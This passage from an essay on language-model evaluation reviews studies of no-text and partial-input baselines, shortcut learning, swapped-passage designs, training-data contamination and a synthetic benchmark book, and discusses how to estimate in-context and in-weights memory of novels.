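A high score without the text shows that someone can answer many questions from general knowledge or from clues in the questions. It does not show that a model ignores the text when given it. A low score shows only that the guesser tested found few clues. A model given the text may still answer correctly by using a shortcut that has little to do with following the story.

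### Students who answered without the passages

Psychologists studied this problem in people long before anyone tested language models on novels. In the reading section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, students read passages and answer multiple-choice questions about them. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, removed the passages in two experiments with 197 college students. Students who saw only the questions still scored well above chance. In a 1994 follow-up, summarised in FairTest's *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002), students without passages got 36% of the questions right on the old SAT and 43% on a new version, compared with the 20% expected from blind guessing among five options.

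Katz and colleagues also found that students who did well without the passages tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and that questions that were hard without the passages tended to be hard with them too. They concluded that performance depends substantially on things unrelated to understanding the passages. These correlations are weak evidence for that, because students with large vocabularies would probably do better with or without the passages, even if everyone who had a passage relied on it.

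The passages did help. Education Week (1994) describes a study in which 350 high school juniors who answered questions without passages scored lower than 10,000 students who had them, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. The researchers had chosen verbally able students for the group without passages, so if the other 10,000 were a more ordinary mix, the gap understates how much the passages helped.

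Success without the passages also depends on who is answering. In *"Passageless" Administration of the Nelson–Denny Reading Comprehension Test*, Ready, Chaudhry and colleagues (2013) gave 115 undergraduates the questions, but not the passages, from a test that psychologists use to diagnose reading disorders in adults. The students got 16 or 17 of 38 questions right on average, about twice the chance level. Those who scored above 120 on a measure of verbal ability got 47% to 50% right, and those who scored 100 or below got 34% to 37%.

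Scores also varied by subject, with the students answering about 55% of the science questions correctly but only about 30% of those on the humanities. One likely reason is that a science passage states facts that a student can learn elsewhere. By contrast, almost nobody can learn the events of a little-known novel except from the novel itself.

### Clues in the other questions

In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (1993), Powers and Wilson also tried to find out how the 350 juniors answered questions without the passages. They report that the students most often chose answers consistent with the other questions, or worked out the missing passage's theme from the whole set of questions. These strategies were also the most successful.

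Freedle and Kostin (1996) found in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* that students guessed a larger share of answers correctly when they had more questions about the same missing passage. They argue that these extra questions artificially raise scores without the passages, and that the SAT is probably a valid reading test after all. But in another follow-up, which FairTest also summarises, Katz and colleagues found that mixing up the order of the questions did not significantly lower the scores. Clues from other questions therefore probably explain some, but perhaps not all, of the students' success.

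The same leak could spoil a test about a novel. Each Book-SORT question quotes two passages from the book, so even a prompt in the no-text condition contains up to 100 words of it. If researchers put 100 questions in one prompt, that prompt would contain up to 10,000 words of the novel. Asking each question in a separate prompt prevents this buildup.

### Training a model on half of each item

Computer scientists often check a test with a partial-input baseline. They remove part of every item, such as the passage, then train a new model on what is left and see how well it does. This differs from testing one model with and without the text, because the new model can learn any pattern that links the remaining part to the answer, including patterns the test's writers introduced by accident.

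Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested models on five collections of reading questions without the real question or without the real passage. For a passage-only baseline, they paired each passage with a random question but kept the original answer. For a question-only baseline, they replaced the passage with a random one or, where the model had to pick its answer from the passage, with gibberish that contained the possible answers.

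| Test | Passage and question | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, task 2 | 100% | 17% | 86% |
| bAbI, task 3 | 39% | 22% | 60% |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

bAbI is a set of 20 tasks with computer-generated stories that use only about 150 different words. The passage-only models scored above 50% on 14 of them. On task 18, a question-only model scored 91%, against 93% for a model that had everything. The stories come from templates, so a model can learn which answers usually go with which kind of story.

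On task 3 and on the missing verbs, a model did better with half of the item than with all of it. Adding a passage can't remove information, so the full-input models must have learned these tasks badly. In such cases, a small or negative gain from the text may reflect a weak model rather than easy questions.

CNN and SQuAD held up much better. In CNN, the model fills in a missing name in a summary of a news story, and the makers of the test replaced all names with labels so that knowledge of famous people would not help. In SQuAD, the model has to pick out the words of a paragraph that answer a question. (The SQuAD scores in the table give partial credit for overlapping words.)

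A low baseline may rise as models improve. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) report a question-only score of 98.5% on SQuAD 2.0, a later version that includes unanswerable questions. They attribute scores like this to knowledge from the model's earlier training and to grammatical cues. This score can't be compared directly with the 4.0% because the dataset versions and set-ups differ too much.

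### A shortcut that needs both halves

A test can have a partial-input baseline at chance level and still be trivially easy. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this with SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Feng and colleagues added a meaningless code word to each sentence. The first sentence got A, C or E, the second got B, D or F, and the combination gave away the answer:

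| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
| **C** | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| **E** | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

Every row and every column contains each answer once. If these nine combinations are the whole test, someone who knows only one of the two code words can do no better than guess among three answers. A model with both code words can get everything right without understanding either sentence.

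They found a milder version of this in the real SNLI. A model that had only the second sentence got 70.10% right. When they added the last noun of the first sentence, its score rose to 74.6%, solving about 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one case, the second sentence was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The model correctly answered that the sentences contradicted each other, apparently because people who face a camera in SNLI are usually smiling. This could be called general knowledge about photographs, but a check that removed the first sentence would have missed it either way.

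Selecting questions that today's non-readers get wrong does not solve the problem, because those questions may still contain patterns that a better model can use. The makers of SWAG, a multiple-choice test, chose wrong answers that a group of simple programs mistook for correct ones, though some of the programs had only part of each item. Feng and colleagues point out that BERT, a stronger model with access to the full items, then solved the test easily.

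### Finding a passage without following the story

Passage ordering has a shortcut of this kind. Book-SORT's no-text scores were close to chance, so the questions alone reveal little about the answers. But when the excerpt is in the prompt, a short program can answer every question by searching the excerpt for passages A and B and picking the one that starts earlier. It would score 100% with the text and 50% without it, and the correction formula would give a remembered share of 1, even though the program could not identify the book's genre.

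Whether this is a flaw depends on what the researchers want to claim. The program gets the order from the text, so its score is good evidence of in-context memory as defined here, but not evidence that it remembers events the way a reader does. The Llama models that Pink and colleagues examined may do something similar, though less exactly, since they relied on a signal of each passage's position.

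Researchers who want to test memory for events could describe the two scenes in new words. String matching would then fail, but a model could still match the meanings and compare positions. They could also ask which of two events happened first in the story when the novel tells the later one first, so that comparing positions would give the wrong answer. Either change would require a new no-text baseline, because a description of a whole scene may contain more clues to its place in the plot than a 50-word quotation.

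### Editing the text to change the answer

A high no-text score, such as 70% of questions answered correctly, does not show that a model ignores the text when given it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

They trained one model on full SNLI items and another on the second sentences alone. The full-input model got 91% right and the partial-input model got 70%. They chose items that the partial-input model or a simple word-counting program had answered correctly, because these were the most likely to contain shortcuts. One researcher rewrote the first sentence of each item so that the correct answer changed, and the other checked the result without seeing the intended answer.

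In one item, the first sentence described a little girl walking an ox in a green field, and the second contradicted it by describing her riding the ox in a desert. The first sentence was then edited so that the ox was carrying the girl through the Sahara, and the second sentence now followed from it. A model that relied only on the second sentence would have kept its old answer.

On 300 edited SNLI items, the full-input model got about 73% right on average. The word-counting program scored 16%, below the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests it still relied mostly on the old cues. The full-input model also got about 75% right on another 300 items from a related task, where guessing gives 50%. It had learned to use the context, even though a shortcut that ignored the context would often have worked on its training data.

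Accuracy was 90% when an item changed from a contradiction to "follows", 42% when it changed from "neither" to "follows", and 76% to 78% for the other four kinds of change. Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, but the 42% result is an exception. The model clearly used the edited sentences, though in some cases badly.

### Some tests encourage models to ignore the text

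Rewriting sentences by hand limits the size of a study. Elazar and colleagues instead automatically replaced one part of each item with the same part of another item chosen at random, across ten collections of questions. An item might, for example, get an unrelated first sentence. The model's answer should then change to a default such as "neither" or "no answer". They measured how often this happened, counting only items where the model's original answer was not the default.

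| Tests | How far a partial-input baseline beat always giving the commonest answer | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (sentence pairs) | About 10 points | 97% to 100% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 20 to 30 points | 47% to 82% |
| Three reading comprehension tests | 32 to 71 points | Over 95% |

When the partial-input baseline was low, as in RTE, the models nearly always responded to the change. When it was high, the results varied: models trained on MNLI often kept their answer after the first sentence was replaced, but models trained on the reading tests hardly ever did, even though those tests had even higher partial-input baselines. Srikanth and Rudinger's conclusion therefore does not hold for every test.

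A further experiment shows that two models can be equally accurate but differ in how much they use the text. Elazar and colleagues found that T5-large changed its answer in 71.5% of the MNLI cases, while another copy, trained with mismatched sentence pairs added to the data, did so in 99.7%. Both copies scored 89.3% on the ordinary test and had the same partial-input baseline, so the difference could not have been detected from either number.

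The experiments also included GPT-3, which answered from instructions without further training. With no worked examples in the prompt, it changed its answer in 92.9% of the MNLI cases. With three sets of examples, it did so in 62.0%, although its ordinary accuracy had improved. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the test during training. Memorised answers alone would not explain why it changed its answer less often when given examples, but the examples may have helped it recognise the test.

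A test that replaces a sentence with an unrelated one is easy to pass. A model that only checked whether the two sentences shared words would change its answer nearly every time. Careful edits like the one about the ox make the test harder because most of the wording stays relevant to the question.

Elazar and colleagues also object to testing a model without the text if it was trained on items with both parts, because it may behave oddly when first given an incomplete item. This objection is weaker for a chatbot, which often answers questions without a passage, but it still applies if the prompt refers to "the passage above" when there is none.

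### Swapping the two passages

A no-text score shows how guessable the questions are for a particular guesser. To find out what a model does with a text, researchers have to change the text and see whether the answer changes. For passage ordering, they could swap the two passages in the excerpt and keep the question the same. This reverses the correct answer, so a guess that was right before the swap becomes wrong.

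Let a be accuracy on the original excerpts, e accuracy on the swapped ones, g the no-text score and u the share of pairs on which the model follows the text. If the model guesses the other pairs as it would without the text, then

a = u + (1 − u)g

e = u + (1 − u)(1 − g).

Adding the two equations removes g:

u = a + e − 1.

Suppose a model scores 0.90 without the text, 0.92 with it and 0.28 after the swap (invented numbers). Then u = 0.92 + 0.28 − 1 = 0.20, so the model follows the text on about a fifth of the pairs and otherwise gives the answer it would have guessed without it. The correction formula also gives 0.20, but it magnifies small errors when the baseline is this high. In the swapped design, a one-percentage-point error in the with-text score changes the estimate by only one point.

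The calculation assumes that a model follows the swapped text as readily as the original, but it may not. GPT-4o, for example, put the stages of a shuffled campfire video back in their usual order. If u differs between the two versions, the formula gives a weighted average of the two values, and with g = 0.90 the swapped version counts nine times as much as the original. If the model follows the swapped text less readily, the estimate will therefore be too low for the original novel. A swap can also leave confusing sentences around the moved passages, so researchers should include a control that moves passages without reversing their order.

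This method works for in-context memory. To apply it to memory in the weights, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on the original novel and another on a version with the scenes swapped.

### A text that overturns a correct answer

A model that answers every question correctly without the text may still rely heavily on the text when given it. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 8 to 32 billion weights on 959 questions, such as what the minimum wage in California was on a certain date. Each question had five options, including "Insufficient information". For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly without any context, which left between 388 and 512 per model.

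The models then received a false statement that supported a particular wrong answer, and on average they switched to that answer in 75.4% of cases. When the statement was true but about the wrong year, place or person, such as California's minimum wage for the year after the one in question, they switched in 29.3% of cases on average. OLMo-2-13B switched in 72.8% of these cases, and the other five models in 16% to 26%.

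When the prompt contained both a correct statement and the false one, the models chose the false answer 3.9% of the time if the correct statement came first and 38.1% if the false one did. Both statements came after the question, so the first was also closer to the question, and the models may have favoured it for either reason.

Some of the models' correct answers without context were probably lucky guesses. On a sample of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues repeated the no-context condition with the options in two other orders. Only 62% of the answers that had been correct in the original order were correct in all three. For these answers, the false statement made the models switch in 55.3% of cases, compared with 71.1% for all the answers that were correct in the original order. Answers that a model knows seem harder to overturn, and a single run does not identify them well.

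The prompt can also make a model withhold an answer that it knows. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to use the context only if it applied to the question, and otherwise to abstain. When the context was a true statement about the wrong year, place or person, the instruction raised the share of "Insufficient information" answers from 12.2% to 77.9%. Correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, although the models had answered all these questions correctly without any context. A cautious prompt can likewise lower a no-text score, so researchers should either require an answer or report refusals separately from mistakes.

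## How can one check that the comparison had no knowledge of the text?

No single check can prove that the comparison model had no knowledge of the text. Researchers can look for signs of such knowledge, or use a text written after the model's training. If the comparison model did have some knowledge of the text, the estimate of memory will be too low.

The correction formula shows by how much. Let m be the share of items that the model can answer because of the text, by any route, and k the share that it could already answer from earlier exposure. If it still knows those items when the text is in the prompt, the formula gives

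(m − k) / (1 − k)

instead of m. With m = 0.60 and k = 0.20, the result is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50. With k = 0.60, it is zero, so a model that had already learned everything it could get from the prompt would appear to remember nothing. The error is small when m is close to 1.

The lower figure still measures something narrower, the share of previously unknown items that the model got from the prompt. Pink and colleagues accept this reading for Book-SORT, where they could not rule out earlier exposure. They write that if the models had already trained on the books, the results would show the effect of "additional rather than initial" memory. Using chance level as the baseline would be no better, because it would also count the earlier memory as an effect of the prompt.

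### What could explain GPT-4's 57%?

The nine Book-SORT books first appeared between 1926 and 1928, so their text could have reached the web long before Project Gutenberg released it. Project Gutenberg released Christie's novel in October 2022, 14 months before the December 2023 training cutoff that *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) gives for the Llama 3 models. It released the other eight books in January and February 2024, just after that cutoff.

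Without the text, GPT-4 scored 57% on pairs of 50-word passages, which could reflect knowledge of the usual order of events, memory of the books or both. The published patterns fit either explanation. GPT-4 did better on longer passages, which offer more clues but also make a book easier to recognise. The models' advantage on close pairs could come from continuity between the passages or from memorised wording, and their advantage on distant pairs could come from plot clues or from memory, since human readers also did best on those pairs.

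Further tests could separate the two explanations:

| Test without the text | Result if GPT-4 uses event-order knowledge | Result if GPT-4 remembers the books |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the book's title out of the prompt | Little change | Lower score, unless the passages give the book away |
| Compare Christie's novel with the other eight books | Similar scores | Probably a higher score on Christie's novel |
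| Use matched pairs from unpublished novels | About 57% | Lower score |
| Ask people who have not read the books | People may also beat chance | No prediction about people |

Book-SORT is large enough for the second test. It has 2,000 pairs of 50-word passages from Christie's novel, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. If GPT-4 scored 55% on each of the other eight books, and all nine counted equally, it would need 73% on Christie's to average 57%. Pink and colleagues plot the models' no-text scores for each book but do not use them to test for earlier exposure. A higher score on Christie's novel would not be enough to show earlier exposure, because passages from detective stories may be easier to put in order. The unpublished novels should therefore include some detective stories.

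Llama 3 8B showed no advantage on Christie's novel when the prompt included an excerpt. It got 89% of the 20-word pairs and 92% of the 50-word pairs right, slightly less than the 91% to 94% it scored on the other books. This is weak evidence, because scores that high leave little room for memory to help and the margins of error are two or three points.

Mixtral 8x22B's estimated remembered share for short excerpts is almost the same even when the baseline is chance level, so any earlier exposure the comparison had to the text could hardly have changed this result.

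The fine-tuning results are more vulnerable to this problem. A model can score near 50% without the text even if it has seen the book, as two models still did after Pink and colleagues trained them on the books. If those models had also seen the books before fine-tuning, the training would have had less to add, and the order questions would not have revealed the earlier exposure.

### Knowledge without the full text

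A model can know a book from summaries, reviews and quotations. Book-SORT's prompts name the book, for example *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, which encourages a model to use anything it has learned about the plot. A plot summary would help mainly with pairs of passages that are far apart in the book.

How to treat this secondhand knowledge depends on what the researchers want to measure. If they want to know how much an excerpt in the prompt helps, the secondhand knowledge belongs in the baseline, because the model has it without the excerpt. If they want to show that a developer trained a model on the novel itself, secondhand knowledge can produce a false positive. Training a comparison model on summaries, as Pink and colleagues did, controls for the plot outline but not for quotations.

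Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024), in *Remember to Forget*, looked for the effect of quotations in OLMo 7B, a model whose developers published its training corpus, Dolma, along with more than 500 saved versions from different stages of training. They gave 14 of these versions the name cloze, in which the model fills in a missing character's name, with 100 passages from each of four books. They chose the books to differ in copyright and in how often they appear online:

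| | Few mentions online | Many mentions online |
|---|---|---|
| Out of copyright | *The Mysteries of Udolpho* | *Pride and Prejudice* |
| In copyright | *The Chosen* | *The Silmarillion* |

Accuracy on the two older books rose noticeably near the end of training, between steps 450,000 and 557,000. Dolma's documentation lists its literary texts last, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model was then training on the full books. The two copyrighted books showed no such jump. OLMo could already fill in a name from *The Silmarillion* at step 50,000, and its scores on both books then stayed fairly steady. One would expect this pattern if scattered excerpts appeared throughout training.

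Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can memorise some of a text from online excerpts even if the full text is not in its training data. A name cloze therefore cannot establish whether a developer used a whole book, unless the training corpus is public.

The conclusion about the test is sound, but the evidence from OLMo is weak. OLMo's average accuracy across 571 English books was at most 0.27%, and one correct name out of 100 could be a lucky guess. The researchers could not find a record of which part of Dolma the model had read at each step. They also inferred from the shape of the curves that Dolma did not contain the full text of the copyrighted books, and they report no search for it.

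ChatGPT's answers on *The Silmarillion* are evidence that a model can answer from knowledge of an author's world. ChatGPT never answered "Melkor", the right name in eight passages, but wrongly answered "Aragorn" four times. Aragorn is a hero of Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, so ChatGPT had apparently recognised the author but not the passage. Guessing without recognising the passage can also give the right answer. In the full English set, the main character was the correct answer 29.48% of the time, so a model that recognised every book and always named its main character would score higher than every tested model's average.

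### Memory varies greatly from book to book

Ma and colleagues measured how much of whole books Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce before its developers trained it to follow instructions. They gave the model 500 tokens from a book, compared its next 30 tokens with the real ones, then moved forward 30 tokens and repeated this to the end of the book. Their main measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two passages share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. A score of 1 means both passages use the same words.

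| Books | Ratings on Goodreads | Median similarity |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 413,400 | 1 |
| *The Time Machine*, *Peter Pan*, *Ethics*, *The First Book of Adam and Eve* | 344 to 546,286 | Above 0.4 |
| *Rosin the Beau*, *Science and Medieval Thought* | 2 and 0 | Below 0.2 |
| Two books added to Project Gutenberg after the cutoff | 0 | Below 0.2 |

In a harder test, the earlier Llama 3 70B received only the first 500 tokens of *Alice* and then continued from its own output. It reproduced the whole book with very high similarity.

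An average over several books can hide one that the model has almost memorized, so researchers should check each book separately. Popularity helps predict which books are most likely to be memorized, probably because popular books have more copies online, but it is not a reliable guide. *The First Book of Adam and Eve* scored above 0.4 despite having only 344 ratings.

A low score is harder to interpret. *Rosin the Beau* and *Science and Medieval Thought* were added to Project Gutenberg before the cutoff, but the model did about as badly on them as on the books added afterwards. Ma and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the two books were missing from the training data or too obscure for the model to memorise.

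A model can also fail a recitation test because of how it answers. The instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 70B scored low on all nine books, including *Alice*, although its developers built it from the version that reproduced *Alice* perfectly. A chatbot that does not continue a passage may still use information it learned about the book to answer a question.

### Searching the training data and choosing newer texts

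Where the training corpus is public, researchers can search it for the book. Finding the full text shows that the model was exposed to it, though not that it remembers anything. A search for exact wording can miss translations, summaries and near-copies like those that Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found, so the model may know the book even if the search finds nothing. A thorough search for a novel would also need to cover its characters' names, distinctive phrases and plot. Outsiders cannot run such a search for most commercial models.

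If the text is newer than the model, no search is needed, but the text may differ from older ones in style and subject. The relevant date is when the text first became available anywhere, which for Book-SORT's books was the 1920s, not the date on Project Gutenberg. A new text may also not stay unknown to later models, because reviewers describe a book once it is out, and the next generation of models may train on both the reviews and the book.

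An unpublished manuscript is a safer comparison. Zhang and colleagues took 100 excerpts from a writer's unpublished draft of a novel, gave ChatGPT ten tokens of each, and counted how many of the next ten it predicted correctly. It scored 0.005, against 0.038 for the lowest-scoring of the four published books they tested. But the draft was in Chinese, and the researchers had machine-translated it into English. Odd phrasing may have made the text harder to predict, which would make the baseline too low and the published books look better remembered than they were. The researchers recommend repeating the test with a draft by a native English speaker.

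### A book made for the test

Researchers can also invent a text. Huet and colleagues did this for their 2025 benchmark, which they describe as "free from contamination". They began with lists of 100 dates, 100 people, 100 places in and around New York and 100 kinds of event, such as a fashion show or a parkour workshop. A program drew one item from each list for every chapter, independently of the other three. It favoured items near the top of each list, with the probability of item i (counting from 0) being

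P(i) = 0.1 × 0.9^i / (1 − 0.9^100).

The first item on each list therefore had about a 10% chance of appearing in any given chapter, and the next a 9% chance. This made some people and places recur often while others appeared once. The program never gave a person or place two events on the same day.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote each chapter separately, with instructions to give the date, place and full name once each, in specified paragraphs. A program checked the wording, and Claude checked that the chapter had one main character, one place, one day and one main event. Of 200 planned chapters, 196 passed within ten attempts, and together they form a book of about 103,000 tokens. In the first chapter, Ezra Edwards demonstrates cat leaps at a parkour workshop on a golf course on 13 September 2025.

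The questions give some details of an event and ask for others. For example, a question may name a person and ask for every date when that person appears, the person's latest location, or all the person's activities in date order. The long book has 686 questions, including 180 with no matching event, which test whether a model makes up an answer. Huet and colleagues scored most answers with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of the correct items it found.

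The table shows average scores on the simpler questions, which do not ask for the latest event or for a chronological list.

| Model and access to the book | No matching event | 1 | 2 | 3 to 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, book in the prompt | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paragraphs found by search | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| o1-mini, book in the prompt | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
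| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on questions and answers | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The first two models did best overall. On chronological questions with at least two correct items, no model found all of them more than 18% of the time. On a shorter book of about 10,000 tokens, GPT-4o and o1-mini scored 0.86 or more in every category, so length caused much of the difficulty. All of these models date from 2024.

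The fine-tuned model's training data included the same single-event questions with their answers, so its score of 0.83 is not evidence that it had learned the story. Every training question had an answer, which probably explains why the model invented one whenever nothing matched.

### Can a model guess the answers in an invented book?

Huet and colleagues gave models the book in the prompt, through search, or through fine-tuning, but report no condition in which models answered without it. A model cannot have seen an invented book before, but it may still be able to guess some of the answers.

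The easiest way for a model to score points without the book is to answer that no event matches the question. A no-text model might well do this, because the prompt for the with-text condition includes an instruction not to invent information. Of the 548 simpler questions, 150 have no matching event, so always giving this answer would score 0.27 on average. Weighted by the number of questions, o1-mini's scores in the table average about 0.35, only slightly better. GPT-4o's scores average about 0.71, which is too high for this strategy to explain.

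The scoring also rewards long lists. When a question has an answer, Huet and colleagues count at most as many of the model's items as there are correct ones, so extra wrong items don't lower the score. If the answer is Central Park, a model that lists 20 New York landmarks including Central Park gets full marks. They adopted this rule because models often added harmless detail, but it would also raise the score of a model that was guessing.

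Common sense is less useful here than in an ordinary novel, because the program chose people, places and events independently. Knowing where people usually hold fire-dancing shows does not help when the book puts one at the Statue of Liberty. A language model judged how realistic the 196 events were, and rated 89 as only somewhat realistic, unrealistic or impossible. On questions with one matching event, GPT-4o scored 0.91 for these less realistic events and 0.74 for the more realistic ones. It should have done worse on the less realistic events if it had been guessing what was plausible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did do worse on them, scoring 0.29 compared with 0.39 for the more realistic events.

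A model may also be good at guessing what it would have written. Huet and colleagues had GPT-4o write another version of the short book from the same plan. On single-event questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 0.94 on the book it had written to 0.77 on GPT-4o's version, while GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.96 to 0.92. GPT-4o's version was also longer, at about 14,000 tokens against 10,000, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Claude had been guessing. Asking both models the questions without either book would show how much each could guess.

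The benchmark is also only temporarily free of contamination. Huet and colleagues put the books, questions and answers online in January 2025, and developers may have trained later models on them. Researchers can generate a new book with different names and dates, but if they reuse the question templates, a model may have learned from the old set that about a quarter of the questions have no answer. They would therefore need a new no-text baseline for each new book and each new model.
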